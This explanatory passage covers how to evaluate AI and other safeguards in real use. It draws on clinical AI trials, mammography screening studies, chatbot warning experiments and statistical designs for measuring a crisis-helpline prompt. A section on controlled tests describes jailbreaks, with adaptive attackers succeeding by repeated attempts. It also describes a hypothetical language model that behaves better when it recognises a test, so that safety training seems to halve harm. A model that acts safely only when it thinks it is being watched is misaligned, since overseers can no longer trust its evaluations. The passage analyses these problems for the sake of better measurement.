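Korom and colleagues also had two AI models grade the visits. GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer treatment errors and o3 found 19% fewer, compared with the physicians' 13%. They suggest that the difference may be due to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians had been rewriting their notes until one AI model stopped flagging problems, so other AI models might rate the result favourably. Noise in the physicians' ratings could also explain the difference. The physicians agreed only modestly with one another about what counted as an error, which would shrink their estimate, as it may have done for OpenAI's clinicians.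 The AI graders agreed with the physicians more often than the physicians agreed among themselves.

### Fewer errors without a clear benefit to patients

A second trial at Penda tested whether patients did better when clinical officers used AI Consult. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or hospital care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who did not know the officer's group decided which cases counted as failures.

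Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The unadjusted odds ratio was 1.08, slightly against the tool. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, it was 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool.

The likely reason is that the trial randomised officers, not patients, and with only 103 officers, chance could spread those with the tool unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than others, the unadjusted comparison partly reflects differences between clinics. The table combines the real patient numbers from these two clinics with invented failure rates, and assumes that the tool cuts failures by 23% at both.

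| | Zimmerman | Pipeline | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with AI Consult | 1,088 | 90 | 1,178 |
| Patients without it | 401 | 585 | 986 |
| Failure rate with AI Consult | 3.08% | 0.77% | 2.90% |
| Failure rate without it | 4.00% | 1.00% | 2.22% |

The tool helps at each clinic but seems to raise failures by 31% when the clinics' figures are combined. In the real trial, the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. The adjustment also stops a few very busy officers from dominating the result. The earlier study avoided most of this problem by randomising within each clinic, and its adjusted and unadjusted results were almost the same.

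Both studies were randomised and they measured different outcomes, so the second did not overturn a favourable estimate from a weaker design. The second trial also found improvements in clinical work. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating with the tool were 1.74 times as high for diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. The same random assignment produced no clear change in patients' health.

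One explanation is that most errors in primary care do not lead to treatment failure. The results from Korom and colleagues imply that physicians saw a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, while treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the later trial. Many patients have minor illnesses that get better whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that better clinical reasoning may change outcomes only slightly.

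A small benefit would have been very hard to detect. In the earlier study, AI Consult prevented a treatment error in about 7% of visits. If one in 50 of those errors would have led to treatment failure, the tool would reduce failures from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 18.6. A trial would need roughly 140,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a halving of failures, and the interval around its result runs from a 45% cut in the odds to an 8% rise. A 13% cut, which would match the fall in treatment errors, is well inside that range.

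Outcomes that seem closer to patients' health can also mislead. In the earlier study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they received the medicine they wanted. A tool that stopped unnecessary antibiotics could therefore increase visits to other clinics while improving care.

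An AI company faces the same choice of which outcome to measure when it evaluates a chatbot filter. It can count harmful answers, which are common enough to measure, but most may never lead to an injury. Injuries matter more but are so rare that even a very large trial may be inconclusive.

### A smaller observational estimate in breast screening

A large observational study and a large randomised trial have both evaluated AI software that looks for cancer in mammograms (breast X-rays). The observational study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between 2021 and 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's scans, and each chose whether to use AI support for that examination. The software tagged some scans as normal. If a radiologist saw nothing suspicious in a scan that the software rated highly suspicious, it prompted them to look again. An examination counted as AI-supported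 if at least one radiologist used the software.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reported 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 6.0 per 1,000 screened without it, an increase of 8%. After adjustment, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, an increase of 17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%).

Adjustment more than doubled the estimate because radiologists tended to use AI on the less suspicious scans. The software had tagged 59.4% of scans in the AI group as normal, compared with 53.3% of the others, so the AI group would have contained fewer cancers to find whether or not AI helped. Eisemann and colleagues could correct for this because the software had assessed every scan in the background, including those that radiologists read without it. In effect, it ran in shadow mode for the comparison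 group, which meant that a major confounder was recorded for both groups.

They also repeated the analysis with a placebo intervention, which should have had no effect. The result was 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. They conclude that no confounding remained, but the interval still allows a bias more than half as large as the main result.

Another figure from PRAIM depends less on adjustment. Of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group, 204 were found after a radiologist accepted the software's prompt to look again. The other radiologist might have caught some of these anyway, so the prompts raised detection in that group by at most 14%. They could plausibly account for a sizeable part of the 17.6% difference. The rest could have come from radiologists concentrating on scans without a normal tag, from confounding or from chance.

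The Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%. The observational estimate is smaller than this, even after adjustment.

| | PRAIM | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided whether to use AI | Radiologists, for each examination | Chance |
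| Readers of each scan with AI | Two | One or two, depending on the AI's assessment |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 6.7 and 5.7, after adjustment | 6.4 and 5.0 |
| Increase in cancers found | 17.6% | 29% |

Chance could easily explain the difference. MASAI had about 53,000 women in each group, and the 95% interval for its increase is roughly 10% to 50%, which overlaps most of PRAIM's interval. The trial's estimate also changed as data arrived. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports rates of 6.1 and 5.1 among the first 80,033 women, an increase of about 20%.

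The two studies also tested different interventions. In MASAI, software analysed every scan in the AI group, decided how many radiologists would read it and marked suspicious areas. In 59% of PRAIM's AI-supported examinations, only one of the two radiologists used AI. We would expect that to produce a smaller effect even without bias, so comparing the studies cannot show how far PRAIM's estimate is from the truth. PRAIM does give an example of radiologists' choices hiding part of an AI system's benefit, since its raw increase of 8% was less than half the adjusted increase.

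Finding more cancers is also a process measure, because some of them might never have become dangerous. In PRAIM, detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, a very early form, rose by 68%, while detection of invasive cancer rose by 8%, with a confidence interval from a 4% fall to a 21% rise. A better sign of benefit is a fall in interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a scan has appeared clear. For MASAI, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a 12% reduction with a confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. AI-supported screening found a larger share of all the cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%. As in Kenya, the result is clearer for doctors' work than for patients' outcomes.

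### Warnings that users noticed but may not have acted on

Users' accounts of a safeguard can be more favourable than the record of what they did. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, tested a browser extension that flags possible problems in chatbot replies, such as invented facts, overconfidence or flattery. The extension ran on the computers of 45 frequent chatbot users for one week without showing its warnings, then showed them in the second week.

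Afterwards, 44 of the 45 participants agreed that the tool had made them more aware of potential harms. In the logs, they challenged a flagged reply, checked a fact or asked for sources in their next message after 8.7% of hidden flags in the first week and 10.8% of visible flags in the second. This difference is small enough to be due to chance. Challenges and corrections rose from 2.4% to 6.2%, but requests for sources fell from 5.0% to 3.1%.

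The participants' survey answers also conflict with each other. In identical weekly surveys, they reported less checking in the week with warnings, although only the fall in seeking other viewpoints was clearly more than chance. But a few weeks later, 26 of the 45 said they checked replies more than before the study. Some said they trusted unflagged replies more, so the warnings may have replaced some of the participants' own checking.

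The study had no group without warnings in the second week, so even a clear change in the logs could have come from something else, such as different topics of conversation. The participants had also volunteered, installed the software and been paid to give feedback on the warnings, so they may have been more attentive than ordinary users and more inclined to say that a tool helped. The logs also miss some behaviour, so a user who looked up a claim in another browser tab would appear to have done nothing.

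### When a controlled test gives the wrong answer

Offline evaluations are free of selection bias, but their results can still be a poor guide to real use.

Many tests of resistance to attack use a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. In OpenAI's tests with known jailbreaks, GPT-5's reasoning model gave a safe response 99.5% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the topic. Real attackers, however, can change their approach after each refusal. Microsoft's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, found the same model highly resistant to generic single-message jailbreaks. Attacks tailored to the model over several messages occasionally succeeded, but took a lot of effort.

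An attacker who tries many times can succeed even when each attempt is unlikely to work. If an attacker tries 1,000 independent variations of a jailbreak and each has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance would be lower if all the variations relied on the same weak idea, and higher if the attacker learned from each refusal.

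Testing against a fixed set of attacks can also rank safeguards in the wrong order. Suppose one filter blocks 95% of published jailbreaks and 30% of new ones, while another blocks 80% of published jailbreaks and 70% of new ones. The first filter scores higher on any test built from published jailbreaks. In use, attackers would soon find that new jailbreaks worked better against the first filter, and the second would probably prevent more harm.

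Ordinary inputs in deployment can also differ from those in a test. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 past scans from British screening services. The system identified 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new scans differed enough from the old ones that the system's threshold for calling a scan suspicious needed resetting. A hospital that relied on the offline result could have started using the system with the wrong threshold.

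Tests can also overstate the effect of safety training if a language model recognises them and behaves better as a result. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of dangerous requests in real use, but to only 2% when it recognises a test. If it recognises a quarter of the test prompts, its measured rate is 8%. Further safety training then teaches it to recognise three-quarters of them and changes nothing else. The measured rate falls to 4%, so the training seems to have halved the harm, but the rate in real use is still 10%.

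Using more test prompts or assigning them to the two versions at random would not correct this error. Prompts copied from real conversations might help, since they contain fewer signs of a test. An A/B test with real users should mostly remove the error, because the model is responding to real requests. But as with the flattering GPT-4o update, the company still has to measure the right outcome.

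## Ways to measure a safeguard's effect in deployment

A company can measure a safeguard's effect in live use in several ways. Each takes its comparison group from a different source, so each can go wrong differently.

As an invented example, suppose a chatbot service with 10 million monthly users shows some of them a prompt with helpline numbers. A classifier gives each conversation a risk score from 0 to 100, and the prompt appears when a user's score first reaches 80. Without the prompt, 1 user in 10,000 would have a self-harm emergency each month, or 1,000 users in total. Of these emergencies, 500 would occur among the 100,000 users (1%) who reach 80. The prompt cuts those 500 to 300, so the total falls by 20%.

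A classifier triggers the prompt, so simply comparing users who saw the prompt with users who didn't would make it look harmful. The table shows what each design would compare instead.

| Design | What the company compares | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Holdback group | Users with the prompt and a random share without it | One user's prompt does not affect another user |
| Randomising organisations | Universities or employers with the prompt and others without it | Effects stay inside each organisation |
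| Staggered rollout in random order | Users who have the prompt and users still waiting, in the same week | Waiting does not itself change behaviour |
| Shadow mode | The classifier's hidden decisions and what later happened to those users | Users would have behaved the same way if they had seen the prompt |
| Threshold comparison | Users who score just above 80 and just below it | Nothing else changes at 80 |
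| Negative control | Users with and without the prompt, on an outcome it cannot affect | The same confounders influence both outcomes |
| Target trial emulation | Similar high-scoring users who had the prompt switched on or off | The logs record every confounder |

### Holdback groups and shadow mode

With a 5% holdback, 500,000 randomly chosen users go without the prompt. The company expects 50 incidents among them in a month, compared with 40 among the same number of users who have it. A count of 50 often varies by about seven in either direction by chance, so one month of data would be only weak evidence of whether the prompt reduces incidents.

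Most of these users never reach a score of 80, so the prompt cannot help them and their incidents only add noise. The company can remove this noise by running the classifier in shadow mode for the holdback group, to record who would have seen the prompt, and then comparing only the high-scoring users in both groups. These users have 50 incidents per 10,000 without the prompt and 30 with it. The Kenyan clinics' hidden alerts served a similar purpose. The company should use only the first time each user reaches 80, because the prompt may change what people write afterwards and therefore change their later scores.

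Shadow mode without a live comparison tests only the classifier. It can show that half of the people who had an incident had first reached a score of 80, but not whether a prompt with a helpline number would have helped them, because nobody in shadow mode sees the prompt. Someone who saw it might call the helpline, or might feel dismissed and stop confiding in the chatbot.

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Typical experiments on these platforms last between three days and three months. Companies tend to reserve long holdbacks for their most important changes, because maintaining an old version takes engineering work and denies some users a better product. According to *SQR* (2018), a paper on releasing features in stages, most long holdbacks end without the company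 learning anything. It recommends them only when there is a clear reason to expect the effect to change over time, such as when users take a while to discover a feature.

A long holdback may also stop measuring the effect of a single safeguard. If the company rewrites the prompt every month for everyone else, a year-long holdback measures the effect of 12 prompts in sequence. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "universal holdout" that courts could require of social media companies. Some users would receive no product updates for six or 12 months, which would measure the combined effect of all the updates. But companies could exempt changes that would be unethical to withhold, and if a crisis prompt were exempt, as it might well be, the holdout would not measure its effect.

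### How many users a rare harm requires

Suppose the company splits its users evenly, with n in each group. Let p₁ be the incident rate without the prompt and p₂ the rate with it. The standard error of the difference between the two rates, which measures how much chance moves it, is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Power is the chance of getting a significant result when the effect is real. For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

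n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ is 0.0001 and, after a 20% cut, p₂ is 0.00008. The sum in the numerator is almost exactly 0.00018, so

n = 7.85 × 0.00018 / 0.00002² ≈ 3.5 million.

The company needs 3.5 million users in each group, or 7 million in total. It would expect about 353 incidents in one group and 283 in the other. Detecting a given percentage cut takes a certain number of incidents, so a harm half as common would need twice as many users.

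A 5% holdback would need about 41 million users in total, or roughly four months of data from this service if each user counts once a month. It would take longer than the even split but leave fewer monthly users without the prompt, about 2 million compared with 3.5 million.

Comparing only high-scoring users considerably reduces the required sample size. Their risk falls by 40%, from 50 to 30 per 10,000, and the formula gives about 15,600 of them in each group. Splitting 3.1 million users evenly between the groups would supply that many high-scoring users.

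Many services are too small even for this, and incident records miss a lot of harm. Teams therefore use proxies, which are more common outcomes that they hope will move in the same direction as the harm. The table uses invented rates and assumes a 20% cut in each outcome.

| Outcome | Rate without the prompt | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm emergency | 1 in 10,000 | 3.5 million |
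| Message that a reviewer judges to show suicidal intent | 1 in 1,000 | 353,000 |
| Risk score that reaches 80 again within a week | 1 in 100 | 35,000 |
| Survey answer reporting severe distress | 1 in 10 | 3,200 |

The prompt may change the proxy without changing the harm. Users who dislike the prompt could learn to avoid the words that trigger it, and their scores would fall while their distress stayed the same. Li recommends reporting the mix of requests alongside the main result, which would show that people had stopped writing about distress but not why.

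Experiments at large platforms suggest that early results usually point in the same direction as later ones, at least for business outcomes. Sigerson and colleagues report that in 200 tests at Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months 95% of the time. But they also describe a Facebook experiment that removed some of the rules for ranking content by quality, including rules against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, so a company that used one month of activity as its proxy would have scrapped the rules, but after two years they were less active.

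Netflix can check its proxies against later outcomes because it has many experiments and those outcomes are common. A company cannot easily do the same for self-harm emergencies because they are too rare to measure, which is why it needed a proxy. It could estimate the link between proxy and harm from ordinary logs, but this brings back confounding. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, where observational methods often misjudged the long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong.

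Surveys can measure harm without relying on the company's own definition of it. Lubin and colleagues contrast Facebook's report that 0.08% of content views broke its bullying rules with surveys in which 11% of 13- to 15-year-olds said someone had bullied them in the past week. Both figures could be accurate because they count different things. A test with only about 2,900 respondents in each group could detect a 20% fall in the survey figure.

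### When users affect one another

A student who receives a helpline number may pass it on to a friend in the holdback group, which makes the prompt look less effective than it is. The company could avoid most of this sharing by randomising whole organisations, such as universities that buy access for their students.

This takes more users, because people in the same organisation tend to have similar outcomes and so provide less independent information. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by

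1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of users in each organisation and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two users in the same one. With 1,000 users per organisation and a correlation of only 0.001, the multiplier is 2. The company would then need about 7 million users in each group, from 7,000 organisations. With far fewer organisations, chance could leave the groups badly unbalanced, as it probably did with the 103 clinical officers in the second Kenyan trial.

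Some safeguards work on the connection between two people, such as a filter on the messages they exchange. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) shows that an existing holdback group can cause later experiments to underestimate the effect of such a safeguard. Suppose a platform keeps new features from 20% of its users, and the filter works only when neither person is in that group. In a small new test, someone who receives the filter has it on only about 80% of her connections. If the effect is proportional to that share, the test will measure 80% of the full effect, and the company can correct the estimate by dividing by 0.8.

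### Releasing the prompt in random order

In a staggered rollout, everyone gets the prompt eventually. The company might turn it on for another random quarter of its users each week. In the second week, half have it and half are still waiting. A news story that raises distress that week affects both halves, so it does not bias the comparison between them as it would a before-and-after comparison.

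The order in which countries get the prompt has to be random. If the company began with the countries that had just had the most incidents, regression to the mean would make the prompt look better than it was. Analysts also need to compare new recipients with people who are still waiting, not with people who got the prompt earlier. If the prompt's effect grows over time, the earlier recipients' incidents will still be falling, and comparing against them will understate the benefit.

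The comparison ends in the fourth week, when nobody is left waiting for the safeguard. This design is therefore poor at detecting effects that take months to appear, and three weeks may be too short to observe enough incidents of a rare harm.

### Just above and just below the threshold

If the company will not randomise at all, the classifier's threshold can still provide a comparison. People who score 79 and 81 are probably very similar, but only those who score 81 see the prompt. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. Suppose the incident rate would rise smoothly with the score if nobody saw the prompt. If the rate is close to 40 per 10,000 just below the threshold and drops to 24 just above it, the prompt has cut incidents by about 40% for people who score around 80.

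The company would need nearly 20,000 users close to the threshold on each side, and more to account for risk rising with the score. The scores should come from a fixed moment, such as each user's first conversation of the month. Otherwise, people who use the chatbot more often will have more chances to cross the threshold. Some users who start below 80 will still see the prompt later, which makes the estimated effect smaller.

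The design fails if something else happens at 80. If the same score also sends the conversation to a human reviewer, the drop in incidents combines the effects of the reviewer and the prompt. The result also applies only to people near the threshold, and someone whose conversation scores 98 may respond differently.

A company could show the prompt to a random half of users who score between 75 and 85, and to everyone who scores higher. This would give it a randomised trial among the users for whom it is least sure the prompt is worth showing.

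### Comparing users who chose for themselves

Suppose the service lets users turn the prompt off, and high-scoring users who leave it on have 55% fewer incidents than those who turn it off. They also report losing money to scams 25% less often. Losses to scams are a negative control, because a helpline number cannot prevent them. The difference suggests that people who leave the prompt on are more careful in general. The vaccine studies had the same problem, since vaccinated people were less likely to die even before the influenza season began.

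If carefulness biased both outcomes equally, the company could correct for it by dividing the ratio for incidents, 0.45, by the ratio for scams, 0.75. The result is 0.60, which matches the true cut of 40%. But the biases may differ. People who turn the prompt off may be in deeper distress without being any more careless with money. The scam figures would then show no sign of bias even though the main estimate was badly wrong, so a negative control can reveal bias but can't rule it out.

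Target trial emulation is a stricter way to analyse the same data. The company first writes down the trial it would ideally run. The participants could be adults who reach 80 for the first time, follow-up could start at that moment, and the outcome could be an incident within 30 days. To avoid immortal time bias, the company then puts each person in the "on" or "off" group according to their setting when they reached 80, even if they change it later.

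An analyst emulating a randomised trial adjusts for what the logs recorded before people chose whether to turn the safety prompt off, perhaps with propensity scores or a doubly robust method. The emulation still fails if people had unrecorded reasons for turning the prompt off. This is less of a problem in the many medical studies that compare two active drugs.

### The objection to withholding a safeguard

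One objection to randomisation is that it leaves some people without a protection the company could give them. A recent case at TikTok shows how serious this objection can be. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that in 2021 the company began withholding a new safety feature from 10% of its American users, about 15 million people. The feature changed the recommendation algorithm to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that the group without it included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. He had viewed more than 7,500 videos in his last two weeks, and 73% of them had themes of sadness or personal struggle. TikTok denies that its tests make the platform less safe for the people in them.

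No one can tell from one death whether the feature would have prevented it. Comparing harm in the two groups might have shown whether the feature worked, but the test was reportedly meant to measure whether it reduced the time people spent on the platform. A test that withholds a protection and measures only engagement puts people at risk without showing whether the protection works.

New York's lawsuit also alleges that TikTok gave non-working versions of safety tools to thousands of people who tried to turn them on. Novak Jones (2026), in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, describes one of these tools as a way to reset recommendations and escape unwanted content. Everyone in both groups chose the tool, so comparing them would give the effect on adopters without selection bias. But people given a non-working version believe they have a protection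 that they lack, and may take fewer precautions as a result. A company could make much the same comparison without deception by telling volunteers that a random half of them will have to wait.

Defenders of randomisation reply that nobody knows whether an untested safeguard works. A crisis prompt could put people off talking to anyone, and most product changes that look promising fail to help when companies test them. In the running example, a 5% holdback would lead to about ten extra incidents a month if the prompt worked as hoped. If it did not work, the company would learn not to rely on it and would have reason to look for something better. This argument weakens as evidence of benefit grows, so the company should decide in advance what result would end the test, as the monitoring board of the hormone trial did.

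Sometimes there is too little doubt about a safeguard's benefit to justify withholding it for a test. Meta delays enforcement on a small sample of rule-breaking content to measure the effect of enforcement, but it never does this for severe violations such as child exploitation imagery. It also limits the delay to seven days, which reduces the harm but restricts the comparison to the first week.

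A randomised order of rollout is easier to defend than a permanent holdback because everyone eventually receives the safeguard. It is easiest to defend when the company cannot reach everyone at once. If the helpline has too few staff to answer millions of new callers, a lottery is a fair way to decide who gets the prompt first. But a company can often turn on a software feature for all its users in a day, and in that case a staggered rollout makes some people wait unnecessarily.

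The company could also give every user a prompt and compare two versions, such as a list of helplines and an offer to connect the user to one. But the difference between two good versions is likely to be small. If the incident rate is 0.8 per 10,000 users with one version and 10% lower with the other, the company needs about 19 million users in each group to detect the difference. The test also cannot show whether either version is better than no prompt.

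### Three proposals for learning more from existing data

Researchers have recently proposed ways to estimate effects without a new trial for every change. None of these researchers has yet compared the estimates with a randomised result for the same change.

The first method is for a company that releases a new model to everyone at once. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026), a paper from Google, compares people who use the same version for different tasks. It scores the model's quality on each task, then averages the scores for each person, weighted by how they divided their time before the release. In the paper's simulated data, the latest version scores 4.41 for coding and 3.77 for creative writing. Someone who spent 80% of their time on coding and the rest on writing therefore gets 4.28, and someone with the opposite mix gets 3.90. If quality matters,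 the first person should use the product more.

Everyone has the same version, so advertising and press coverage at the launch should not bias the comparison if they affect coders and writers equally. The method also assumes that the two groups would otherwise have had similar trends in use, after adjustment for recorded differences. Tribbia presents it as a way to use uneven improvement between tasks, but notes that it still works when every task improves by the same amount. In that case the estimate depends on differences between coders and writers that existed before the release.

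In simulated data on 100,000 users, the method recovered 88% of a known effect on how often people used the product, and 102% after a correction for errors in measuring their habits. The same correction made two other estimates worse, including the estimated effect on the risk that users leave, which rose to 158% of the true value. The simulation was built to satisfy the method's main assumption, so it could not test that assumption.

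That assumption would be hard to believe for the crisis prompt, because the users most exposed to better crisis responses are those who had recently written about distress. They are at higher risk than people who write code, and many would have recovered anyway.

The second proposal, from Chen and Oberst's *Just Trial Once* (2025), is to use a trial of an earlier model to calculate the best and worst results that an updated model could have. Suppose the company tested the prompt at a threshold of 80 and now wants to use a more accurate classifier at a threshold of 90. Users who score between 80 and 89 would no longer see the prompt, and the trial's control group shows how such people fare without it. Users who score 90 or more saw the prompt in the trial. Chen and Oberst assume that people respond at least as well to a prompt from a more accurate model, so the trial gives an upper limit on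 the number of incidents.

A threshold of 70 is much harder to assess. Suppose another 100,000 users score between 70 and 79. Nobody in that range saw the prompt in the trial, so the method can only place the number of incidents among them between 0 and 100,000. That range is too wide to be useful, because the whole service has only 800 incidents a month. The same problem will arise for any rare harm when an update extends a safeguard to new people.

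Chen and Oberst tested their method on a simulated trial of 5,000 patients. The more accurate of two new models improved survival less, because it raised alerts for patients whom doctors were probably already watching. They recommend including several models in the original trial to check some of the assumptions and assess a wider range of updates.

In the follow-up *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), who include both researchers, consider the assumption about accuracy likely to fail in most settings. A doctor who trusts an accurate model may follow it even when it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that greater accuracy helps when a prediction is correct and does harm when it is not, and that correct predictions never lead to worse outcomes than incorrect ones. Their method, which they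 also tested by simulation, can narrow the range of possible results. It works best when researchers know the right answer for everyone in the trial, but a chatbot company seldom learns which users were really in crisis.

The third proposal, from *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, is to log a second reply that the user never sees. This could help evaluate helpline suggestions that the model makes in its own words, but not the prompt at 80, which follows a fixed rule. The analyst selects conversations where only one of the two replies mentions a helpline, then compares users who saw that reply with users who saw the other, weighting each user by how likely the model was to produce the reply they saw.

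The second reply must come from the same model version with the same settings. The estimate also measures the effect of the whole reply. If replies that mention a helpline also tend to be longer and kinder, the estimated effect of the helpline will include the effect of the kindness.

The paper demonstrates the method with an invented linear model. In practice, an analyst has to discard conversations where both replies mention a helpline, because they offer no comparison. A well-trained language model would suggest a helpline to someone in obvious crisis almost every time, so the analyst would learn least about the people at greatest risk.
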